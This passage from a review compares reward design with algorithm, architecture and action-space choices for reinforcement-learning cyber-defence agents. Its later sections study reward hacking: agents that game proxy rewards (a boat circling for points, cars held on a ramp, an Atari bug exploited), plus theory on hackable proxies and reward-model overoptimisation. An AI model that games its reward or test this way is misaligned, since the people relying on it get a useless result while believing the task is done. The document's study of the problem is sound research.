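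The usual alternative is trial and error, in which the designer trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the weights and trains again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using the hungry and thirsty agent from Singh and colleagues' grid experiment. They compared rewards across learning algorithms and training settings and found that a reward can overfit, meaning it works well with the algorithm used to tune it but less well with another. They then watched experienced practitioners design rewards for the task and found the same problem.

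Many of the practitioners also judged each action in each state separately, whereas an agent maximises the total reward. Yawning Titan's half-point for doing nothing is reasonable for one quiet step, but over an episode it can add up to 50 points, enough to offset the penalty for isolating five nodes.

The network-defence results contain a similar reversal, although nobody tuned those rewards for a particular algorithm. On 50 hosts with decoys, adding action costs to the per-host penalty slightly improved the average PPO defender. With DQN, the same costs raised the average number of compromised hosts from 11.1 to 20.6, so a team that chose its action costs by testing PPO would have been wrong about their effect on DQN.

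Some researchers now have language models write the rewards for cyber gyms. They give the model a description of the simulation and several attacker and defender personas that prefer different actions, and the model proposes rewards for these personas. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a group of defenders on those rewards. Early results suggest that this can produce effective defences against varied attackers. However, effectiveness against attackers doesn't show how much disruption the defenders caused. The language model has to choose a weight for each term, just as a person does, so its rewards need the same indifference tests.

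### Changing priorities after training

Better weights can't remove a conflict between two goals. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that had to fill marked squares with living cells without disturbing the patterns around them. Across a range of penalties for disturbance, agents earned a moderately high reward or caused few side effects, but none did both. On a combined score, they all did worse than an agent that took no action.

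Priorities in network defence may also change during an attack, when there is no time to retrain. In October 2026, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a way to deal with this in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They modified CAGE 2 so that some servers mattered for confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). In the smallest network, which had 16 hosts, the authentication server counted towards all three goals, the database towards confidentiality and availability, and the front-end server towards integrity and availability.

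Mujtaba and colleagues left these three servers out of the ordinary reward, and a PPO defender trained on that reward never chose an action that favoured them. When an attacker targeted the servers, the defender's loss of resilience (a weighted count of successful attacks on them) was 0.61, the same as for a defender that only watched the network.

They then tried to make defenders protect the servers in two ways. The first adds a bonus during training:

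reward = rescaled CAGE reward + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the defender's action helps the chosen goal and 0 otherwise, and λ is its weight. The second leaves the trained defender alone and changes how it picks actions while it is running:

action probabilities = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × priority policy

The priority policy follows a formula that favours actions that protect the chosen servers. With α at 0.5, each policy has equal weight. In an adaptive version, α is 1 while the defender can see that the attacker has hit one of those servers, and 0 otherwise.

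On the 16-host network, with the bonus at λ = 3, defenders trained to protect confidentiality chose a helpful action on 90% of steps. That share fell to 72% on 31 hosts, 55% on 46 and 6% on 61. The adaptive method stayed at 51% or 52% throughout, and using only the priority policy gave 100%.

Those last figures are weak evidence of robustness. The priority policy picks helpful actions by design, so it will score close to 100% on a network of any size, and an equal mixture will score about half. The loss of resilience is a better test because it depends on what the attacker achieves. With availability as the goal, against the attacker that targets the three servers, the results were:

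| Defender | Loss of resilience, 16 hosts | Loss of resilience, 61 hosts | CAGE reward, 16 hosts | CAGE reward, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors the network | 0.61 | 0.63 | −3,199 | −9,248 |
| PPO with the ordinary reward | 0.61 | 0.61 | −588 | −2,358 |
| Bonus in training (λ = 3) | 0.01 | 0.61 | −1,146 | −2,938 |
| Priority policy only (α = 1) | 0.09 | 0.08 | −5,492 | −47,764 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | 0.08 | −1,842 | −17,074 |

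The bonus gave the best protection on the small network and none on the largest. Adjusting the policy at run time protected the servers on both networks, but the other hosts fared much worse. On the 61-host network, even the adaptive defender's reward was almost twice as bad as that of a defender that only watched. Restores can explain little of this gap, since they subtract at most 500 points in a 500-step episode.

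The trade was better for other goals and attackers. When the goal was confidentiality on 61 hosts, the adaptive defender's reward was −4,332 and its loss of resilience was 0.32. The defender with the bonus did about as well, at −4,028 and 0.35, even though it chose helpful actions on only 6% of steps. So the bonus failed less completely on the largest network than the shares of helpful actions suggest. When the attacker ignored the special servers, the adaptive defender's reward was slightly better than ordinary PPO's.

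Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted as the network grew, since the number of available actions rose from 178 to 673. They kept the same PPO settings and tried weights only up to 3, so a larger weight or more training might have helped. The same λ can also correspond to a different number of CAGE points on each network, because they rescaled the CAGE reward by its running average and spread before adding the bonus.

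The bonus may also have a loophole. The defender earns it for blocking or undoing an attack on a special server, but not if the attacker never gets that far. As with the bicycle, the defender could in principle collect more by letting attackers keep reaching the special servers. There was no sign of this on the small network, where defenders with λ at 3 had a loss of resilience of 0.01 or less against attackers that went straight for the special servers.

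The resilience measure also weights its goals, giving confidentiality 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. A successful attack on the authentication server affects all three goals and so counts 1.0, while an attack on the database counts 0.8 and one on the front-end server 0.4. A defender that protects confidentiality leaves only the front-end server exposed, and one that protects integrity leaves the database exposed. On 16 hosts, the adaptive confidentiality defender had a loss of 0.28 and the adaptive integrity defender 0.54, close to the two-to-one ratio between the database and front-end weights. The integrity defender may have protected its own goal just as well and scored worse because the server it left exposed counts twice as much.

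## Reward design compared with architecture, algorithm and action space

A network-defence agent's reward can lead it to abandon an important server, but so can the learning algorithm, the neural network, the list of actions or a simulator bug. Hicks and colleagues make the strongest claim about which of these matters, arguing that learning algorithms such as PPO and DQN "are not the main bottlenecks" in network defence and that the core difficulty is turning a particular defence problem into a reinforcement-learning task.

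They offer this as an opinion, without an experiment to test it. Their paper came out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. Because Hicks and Bates also wrote the studies of sparse and dense rewards, the opinion and those experiments are not independent evidence.

The claim also covers more than rewards, because Hicks and colleagues count what the defender observes, which actions it can take and how simulated steps correspond to events on a real network as part of setting up the task. Their claim about algorithms could therefore hold even if the list of actions mattered more than the reward. They also see a role for architecture, warning that standard neural networks can struggle when a single list describes every host, especially if the computer network's layout varies.

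### What would show that the reward is decisive

To compare the effect of reward design with that of other design choices, a researcher would have to change the reward while keeping the algorithm, neural network, actions and simulator the same, then change each of those while keeping the reward the same. Every agent would need a score that doesn't depend on its training reward, such as the number of compromised hosts. The researcher would also have to test combinations, because the effect of one change can depend on another.

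Bates and colleagues trained defenders on each of their rewards with both PPO and DQN in Yawning Titan, which provides part of such an experiment. These are the average numbers of compromised hosts for defenders with decoys, across all five network sizes:

| Order of play | Per-host penalty, PPO | Clean-network reward, PPO | Per-host penalty, DQN | Clean-network reward, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
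| Attacker first | 4.13 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Defender first | 2.98 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 2.12 |
| Alternating | 11.75 | 6.91 | 9.30 | 1.42 |

When the attacker moves first, changing either the reward or the algorithm fixes most of the problem. With PPO, replacing the per-host penalty with the clean-network reward lowers the average from 4.13 to the optimum of 0.90. Keeping the penalty but replacing PPO with DQN lowers it from 4.13 to 1.31, almost 90% of the same improvement. A team that started with PPO and the per-host penalty and varied only one of them would conclude that the one it varied was decisive.

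With the alternating order, the new reward alone saves 4.8 hosts and the new algorithm alone saves 2.5, but together they save 10.3. One possible reason is that DQN learns more from the few clean steps an untrained defender manages in this order, because it reuses stored steps while PPO discards each batch after a few passes.

When the defender moves first, the clean-network reward gives better results than the per-host penalty with PPO but worse results with DQN. The clean-or-lost reward, at 1.25, also trails the per-host penalty with DQN. These DQN results don't fit the statement by Bates and colleagues that one of their two better sparse rewards performed best in every Yawning Titan configuration, with both algorithms. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough that the reversal between PPO and DQN could be chance.

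### PPO against DQN across all settings

Averaging over the three orders of play hides these differences and makes the reward look more important than the algorithm:

| Reward | PPO | DQN | PPO score ÷ DQN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-or-lost reward | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| Clean-network reward | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| Per-host penalty with action costs | 6.21 | 5.44 | 1.1 |
| Per-host penalty | 6.29 | 3.80 | 1.7 |
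| Total-loss penalty | 10.29 | 5.98 | 1.7 |

With PPO, defenders trained on the worst reward lose about five times as many hosts as those trained on the best. Changing the algorithm changes the score by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8. This is the study's strongest evidence that the reward matters more than the algorithm.

However, the comparison is uneven because it tests five rewards but only two algorithms. One of the five, the total-loss penalty, poorly matches the defender's goal. Including a bad enough option can make any factor look important, as an algorithm that chose actions at random would have done for algorithms. Without the total-loss penalty, the gap between the best and worst rewards falls to a factor of 3.1 with PPO but is still 4.9 with DQN.

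The averages also depend heavily on the largest network, which has more hosts to lose. The 50-host results account for about two thirds of the PPO average for the clean-or-lost reward. Bates and colleagues used near-default settings for both algorithms, so the table can't show how well either could perform with tuning.

In MiniCAGE, the algorithm matters at least as much as the choice between the two most plausible rewards. Switching from the standard reward to the clean-network reward reduces the number of compromised hosts by 0.12 with PPO and 0.09 with DQN. Switching from DQN to PPO reduces it by 0.16 with the standard reward and 0.19 with the clean-network reward. A defender with PPO and the standard reward does slightly better, at 1.41 compromised hosts, than one with DQN and the clean-network reward, at 1.48. PPO is the better algorithm in MiniCAGE, whereas DQN was usually better in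 Yawning Titan.

In MiniCAGE, a bad enough reward still matters more than the choice of algorithm. Defenders that lost points only when the attacker disrupted the operational server averaged 2.77 compromised hosts with PPO and 2.75 with DQN. The evidence that a poor reward can make a defender perform badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that designers should keep refining a reasonable one.

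Changing either the reward or the algorithm can also fix the same problem. When the defender moved first on Yawning Titan's ten-host network without decoys, standard PPO often failed with the clean-network reward. Switching to the clean-or-lost reward brought the average down to the optimum. So did keeping the clean-network reward and using the modified PPO from the reward-shift experiments.

Bates and colleagues changed the neural networks only in the modified PPO, along with other things. All the main PPO runs used the same small policy network, whether the agent defended 2 hosts or 50. The network's input includes a map of which hosts connect to which, so for 50 hosts it could reach about 2,600 numbers.

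When the attacker moved first on 50 hosts, every run with the clean-network reward found an optimal defence, so this neural network was large enough to represent one. The per-host penalty therefore didn't fail in the same setting because the neural network couldn't represent a good policy. A different neural network might still have made that policy easier to find, but the study has no runs that could show this.

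### Graph-based defenders

An ordinary neural network takes the hosts as a list in which each host must keep the same position. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) replaces the list with a graph. Each host starts with a few numbers, such as its vulnerability and whether it is compromised. A graph neural network averages these with the numbers of neighbouring hosts and passes the result through a layer that uses the same weights for every host. After two rounds, each host's numbers summarise everything within two links of it.

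Another shared layer turns each summary into a score for every action on that host. A new host adds more scores, so the defender needs no retraining. King and colleagues also built two other versions. One gives each host a summary of the whole network, and the other, a fixed-order version, joins all the host summaries into one list before choosing an action.

They trained defenders on one random network in Yawning Titan for 5 million steps and tested them on 50 new random networks of the same size. A score of 1 means that the attacker never compromised a host:

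| Defender | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list of hosts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph network, fixed host order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph network, any host order | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph network, any order, with whole-network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The three graph-based defenders used the same algorithm and reward, so the differences in their results come from architecture. On 40 hosts, those results ranged from near-total failure to near-perfect defence. The results on smaller networks are less consistent. King and colleagues write that both flexible defenders more than doubled the scores of the list-based methods, but on 10 hosts the simpler flexible defender scored 0.27, compared with a list-based score of 0.25.

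Architecture mattered far less when defenders were tested on the same network they trained on. King and colleagues trained the same three designs on CAGE 2 and added up their scores over three episode lengths and two attackers. The fixed-order defender scored −57.3 and the two flexible ones scored −60.1 and −62.1, while the competition's winner scored −54.6. When the researchers renumbered every host without retraining the defenders, the fixed-order defender's score fell to about −1,951, little better than the score of about −1,999 for random actions. The flexible defenders' scores changed by less than 2%.

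Bates and colleagues always tested defenders on the kind of network they had trained on, with the hosts in the same order, which is the setting where architecture is least likely to matter. A better reward is unlikely to help a list-based defender cope with renumbered hosts, because a defender trained on one network has no way to learn that the order might change.

The type of graph network made little difference. King and colleagues compared four standard types on CAGE 2 after a shortened training run of 100,000 episodes, and total scores ranged from −77.6 to −84.2. The best type differed from the worst at p = 0.04, which is weak evidence given several comparisons, and did not differ reliably from the other two. Wider networks did somewhat better but took much longer to train. Training length apparently mattered more than the type of graph network, since the fully trained defenders scored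 around −60.

Another way to handle changing networks is to treat each host as a separate entity and use a transformer, which can weigh any number of entities against each other. Bates and colleagues credit Symes Thompson, Caron and colleagues (2023) with applying such entity-based policies in Yawning Titan so that defenders could work across different layouts. They call that work "orthogonal to reward design", which fairly describes its aim, but the two choices may still interact in their effect on the score, as the results for PPO and DQN show.

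### A new representation with a shaped reward

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* comes closest to testing reward and architecture together. Dudman and Bull extended PPO with a system called TERLA and tested it on CAGE 4, where five defenders protect different parts of a larger network and ordinary users also need access to services.

TERLA turns each observation into a graph, and two graph layers compress it into 70 numbers, however many hosts there are. PPO then chooses between five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule uses the intrusion alerts to pick the host. TERLA also hides new observations from a defender until its current action finishes. Restoring a machine takes five steps in CAGE 4, and the simulator ignores any command the defender gives in the meantime. Without this change, the defender would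 learn from actions that never happened.

The original CAGE 4 reward is the same for all five defenders. Dudman and Bull replaced it with a shaped reward that covers only the defender's own part of the network. It depends on the number of intrusions and the reliability of services, and gives double weight to services on machines that control physical equipment. It contains no penalty for restoring a machine. They scored every defender on the original reward over 100 episodes:

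| Defender | Original reward | Shaped reward and action waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 | −6,300 |
| PPO with TERLA | Not tested | −2,773 |

For ordinary PPO, changing the reward and adding action waiting made the score about 3,500 points worse. Adding TERLA to that setup made the score about 3,500 points better. Because the two effects are about the same size, the results don't show whether the reward or the representation matters more.

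Dudman and Bull report no score for TERLA with the original reward, so we also can't tell whether TERLA needs the shaped one. They write that it does, because a shared reward gives too little information about any one defender's actions. But if TERLA had scored −2,000 with the original reward, that would mean the shaped reward lowered its score and TERLA did well despite it.

It is also unclear whether the shaped reward is the change in the network's health since the previous step, as described in the text, or the current level of health, as in the printed formula. Over a long episode both versions favour the same behaviour. But with the study's γ of 0.97, rewarding changes is equivalent to rewarding only 3% of the level at each step, plus a constant. Learning algorithms can be sensitive to a difference in scale that large.

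TERLA changes the action space as well as the architecture. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues report in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* that ordinary CAGE 4 defenders choose from more than 80 actions, and the one with three subnets from more than 200. Cutting that to five, with a sensible rule for choosing the target, could produce much of the improvement without any graph network.

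The clearest benefit of the new architecture is that one defender can learn from the whole network. Because TERLA's neural network is the same size for every part of the network, Dudman and Bull could train a single agent on all five parts and then deploy five copies. It scored −2,048, compared with −2,773 for five agents each trained only on its own part. The reward formula and the actions were the same, so the improvement probably came from more varied experience. The TERLA defenders acted on 6% to 7% of steps, while ordinary PPO defenders acted on about a third.

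Rigoni and colleagues varied more factors in CAGE 4 than anyone else here, but mostly one at a time. PPO-based methods did better than two alternatives, one of which learns action values as DQN does. Adding memory to the neural networks made PPO slightly worse, and letting the defenders exchange messages brought no lasting benefit. Defenders rewarded for their own part of the computer network, or with a mixture of that reward and the shared one, did worse than defenders given only the shared reward. This agrees with Dudman and Bull's result for ordinary PPO.

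The two studies suggest that individual rewards are a poor choice for ordinary PPO in this simulator, although TERLA did well with them. But Rigoni and colleagues averaged only five training runs per method, and their reported search for good settings used only PPO, which may have helped PPO win. They also score defenders by average reward per episode without explaining whether those with a mixed reward were scored on that reward or on the original one.

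They also found that the defenders' most common actions stayed largely the same across reward schemes, which counts against the idea that reward design determines everything a defender does. But these schemes mostly divide up the same penalties differently, while the rewards that Bates and colleagues compared differ in which states count as good.

### Adding, removing and combining actions

In Yawning Titan, adding a decoy action can matter more than changing the reward. When the defender moves first, PPO defenders with the clean-network reward average 5.11 compromised hosts without decoys and 0.27 with them, using the same algorithm and hidden layers. With the per-host penalty, decoys lower the average only from 3.10 to 2.98.

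Part of this gain comes from the task becoming easier. A decoy placed in advance can stop an attack altogether, so the best possible score, which no reward can improve on, falls from 0.90 to 0. Decoys also make the clean-network reward easier to earn, because the network can now be clean at the end of a step even when the attacker attacks last. A designer comparing rewards for this order of play would have preferred the per-host penalty before adding decoys and the clean-network reward afterwards.

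An unnecessary action can make learning harder. When the attacker moved first, adding the decoy action raised the average number of compromised hosts from 3.22 to 4.13 for defenders trained with the per-host penalty, while defenders trained with the clean-network reward stayed at the optimum.

The team that won CAGE 2 improved its defender by reducing the number of actions it could choose from. According to Bates and colleagues (2023), the team first used a version of DQN, then switched to PPO because it was concerned about unstable training. The plain PPO defender wasted steps by placing the same decoy twice or choosing a weak one, so the team merged the decoy actions into one and let a fixed rule choose the decoy.

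The fixed rule puts human knowledge of decoys into the action list instead of the reward. A bonus for good decoys might have taught the same lesson, but the defender might then have collected bonuses instead of protecting the network. The fixed rule avoids that risk but also stops the defender from discovering a better way to place decoys. Bates and colleagues report no score for the winning design without the rule, so the rule's contribution to the win is unknown.

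### Simulator bugs and the order of play

The two bugs that the organisers later fixed in CAGE 2 affected the winner's score even though its design stayed the same. One made an attack fail on two of the user machines. The other made the defender's first observation show every host as already scanned by the attacker. Bates and colleagues trained the same design in both versions of the simulator, so their comparison isolates a single factor unusually well.

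The simulator fixes worsened the 100-step score against B-line by 2.2 points, a larger change than any produced by rescaling the penalties or rewarding quiet steps. Against Meander, the fixes worsened the score by only 0.4 points, far less than dividing all the penalties by ten did.

King and colleagues' best graph-based defender finished less than 3 points behind the CAGE 2 winner in total over six tests. A bug that lowers a score by 2.2 points in a single test could easily reverse such a ranking, so researchers need to compare agents in the same version of the simulator.

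The order of play in Yawning Titan has a similar effect. With the clean-or-lost reward, PPO defenders with decoys average 0.61 compromised hosts when they move first and 4.50 with the alternating order. The alternating order makes the problem itself harder, so it isn't something a designer can improve the way they can improve the reward. But a designer who tests only one order may choose the wrong reward or algorithm for the others.

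### Programs trained to attack

Researchers also use reinforcement learning for penetration testing, in which an authorised attacker looks for a way into a network. Unlike a defender, an attacker may have to take many correct actions before it receives any reward.

The Network Attack Simulator (NASim) is a common simulator for this work. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) gives its reward as the value of the hosts the agent compromises minus the cost of its actions. The study also uses a version of the first CAGE challenge without action costs. Discounting already encourages speed there, so action costs aren't needed for that purpose, but they can still be useful if some actions use more resources or are more conspicuous than others.

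In NASim, the number of actions is the number of hosts multiplied by the total number of exploits, scans and ways of gaining higher privileges. With 12 of these, an attacker has 120 actions on a 10-host network and 600 on a 50-host network. A reward that works on the small network may fail on the large one simply because the attacker takes longer to find its first success.

*Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) compares Q-learning, DQN and A3C in an extended version of NASim. It criticises earlier studies for comparing agents only with random actions, or for checking only whether an agent can solve the one network it trained on. Almost any agent that learns something will pass those tests, so they can't show whether reward or architecture matters more.

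None of these studies of attackers and defenders tests several rewards with several architectures in every combination, which would separate their effects. Outside security, Sorg, Singh and Lewis came closer with an experiment on Acrobot, where a better reward often helped more than changing the resolution of the agent's value estimates. But Acrobot is a small task, and that resolution is only roughly comparable to the design of a neural network.

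A useful first experiment in network defence could test all eight combinations of two rewards, two algorithms and two architectures. With 25 runs of each, it would train 200 defenders, compared with the 3,750 that Bates and colleagues trained with PPO alone. Testing each defender on renumbered and unfamiliar networks as well as its own would show whether the relative importance of reward changes where architecture could make a difference. Faster simulators would make larger versions of the experiment practical for attackers too. *NASimJax* (2026) describes a rewrite of NASim that runs up to 80 times faster than existing simulators, and lists architecture and larger action spaces among the topics for future work.

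## How optimising a proxy reward goes wrong

A reward can also be wrong even when no one has added a bonus to it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

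DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The mechanism is the same as in the checkpoint task, where the agent could collect a bonus every time it arrived. But in OpenAI's account, the agent trained on the game's score, so the points were a proxy for the whole objective instead of a supplement to it.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. A reward for success alone was enough when attempts began at points along a successful run, but not when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. One solution was to add smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the first brick. In one version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the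 arm flipped the brick over, which presumably raised that point without lifting the brick. Another agent never stacked the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

In the published version, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step and a finished stack earns 1. Holding it for a whole 150-step episode therefore earns at most 75, while agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If the earlier version had similar values, holding the brick was a poor policy even under the reward as written, and training had got stuck. The boat, however, earned more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally.

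Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether their CAGE 2 defenders protected the network only as a side effect of pursuing some unintended objective. They hid parts of the defenders' observations and measured how the score changed. A PPO defender facing the Meander attacker normally scored about −18. Its score fell to −45 when it couldn't see which hosts the attacker had scanned, and to −781 when it couldn't see which hosts the attacker had access to.

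Foley and colleagues don't describe an exploit, but their test could easily have missed one. CAGE 2's penalties depend on the attacker's access, so a defender that exploited a flaw in them would probably need the same information as one that defended the network as intended.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

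J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom avoids this. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no change in which rooms it cleans raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

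This second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1. If it instead cleans only the attic on 40% of days and does nothing on the others, both returns are 0.4, so the proxy return has risen while the true return has fallen.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

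The proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. To get the return, we multiply each count by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results. Each policy is then a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the return increases. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so from a point inside it, small changes are possible in every direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward point the same way, some of those changes raise one return and lower the other.

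Suppose x and y are the visit counts for two useful actions. The true return is x + y and the proxy return is x + 0.9y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1.05 increases the proxy return by 0.055 but reduces the true return by 0.05.

Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones, isn't enough because both sets still contain small solid regions. But for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, we can gradually turn the true reward towards a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way, and stop when the first pair is about to switch order. Those two policies then tie, so the proxy has lost a distinction without reversing any. The robot that never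 acts at random has only eight policies, which is why it could have a safe proxy that left out the kitchen. PPO searches over stochastic policies, so this result offers it little protection.

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the entire ranking of policies and is unhackable with respect to the original reward. Preserving only the best policy would not be enough, because training often stops before reaching it, and changes lower in the ranking can then matter.

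The theorem also implies that at least one of the two rewards Bates and colleagues compared is hackable, for any goal the security team could express as a reward function. An unhackable reward would have to rank policies exactly as the team does. The clean-network reward and the per-host penalty can't both do this, because they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

That conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny and the agent is unlikely to find the policy that causes it. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict". A proxy for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

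### What happens as optimisation continues

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that keeps optimising a proxy that includes only some of the attributes of the world a person cares about. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards.

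In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being fall to 0, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, but the total drops to 14.1, lower than at the start.

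Under stronger assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. They assume that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low, and that the agent optimises the proxy as far as it can. The proof doesn't cover attributes that the agent can't affect or that use no shared resources.

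The defenders that restored a machine on all 100 steps did something similar, since the clean-network reward omits disruption to users.

One remedy in the paper is to make the agent hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This requires protecting things that nobody has listed. Another remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't interfere with the updates.

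A proxy can also fail by adding rewards for intermediate states that are useful only as a route to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies in which these added rewards are small. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for each step at an intermediate state, the agent can average 5 per step by staying there forever, even though the added reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

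### Why the true return rises first and then falls

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it using the same picture of policies as points in space. The possible policies form a region with flat sides, and training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest, training from inside the region first raises both returns. When training reaches a side of the region, it has to continue along that side, which may lower the true return.

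Suppose a boat in a simplified race can use its fuel to make progress along the course or to circle for targets. It has one unit of fuel. A unit of progress uses all of it, and a unit of circling uses half. The true return is the amount of progress, and the proxy return is progress plus circling, so the angle between the two reward vectors is 45 degrees.

| Point in training | Circling | Progress (true return) | Proxy return |
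|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the fuel is in use | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Training increases progress and circling equally until the boat is using all its fuel. After that, training can raise the proxy return only by replacing progress with circling, which uses less fuel per point.

The proxy return also rises more slowly after this turn. Moving one unit of distance through the space adds about 1.41 to the proxy return before the turn and only 0.45 after it. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle thought possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training when

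proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(θ) × length of the proxy reward

In the boat example, the proxy's length is 1.41. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1, so training stops just as the true return peaks. If an overconfident designer set θ to 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37, and training would continue until the boat made no progress.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. The true return fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. That figure counts any fall, however small, and people don't choose rewards at random, so it is weak evidence of how often designed rewards fail. The falls were less severe for agents with a lower discount factor. This matches the checkpoint task, where a higher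 discount factor made a harmless bonus harmful.

Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the environment. The method is cautious because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could start to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. It also requires estimating visit counts, which takes a lot of resources in a large environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

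### More capable agents can do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine deliberately flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes, and the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size.

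In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average commute, and the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, so that traffic on the highway never had to slow down. This can raise the average speed even though the stopped cars count as zero. For example, with 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, the average is 25 metres per second if the car merges and all 20 travel at that speed. If it stays on the ramp and the others travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

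A larger network raised the traffic agents' training reward but lowered their performance on the true objective. A better architecture may therefore help only once the reward is good enough.

Besides size, more precise actions in the traffic task and more accurate information about infections in the COVID task lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, the true reward fell when the agent trained for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, although the paper's summary lists this proxy as harmless.

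Another Atari proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, with the game score as the true objective. Larger networks mostly did better on both measures, because they flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while time went on, so they survived without doing anything.

### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

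*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied proxies that are themselves neural networks. A reward model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and a language model is then trained to produce responses that it scores highly. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models learned from most of those labels.

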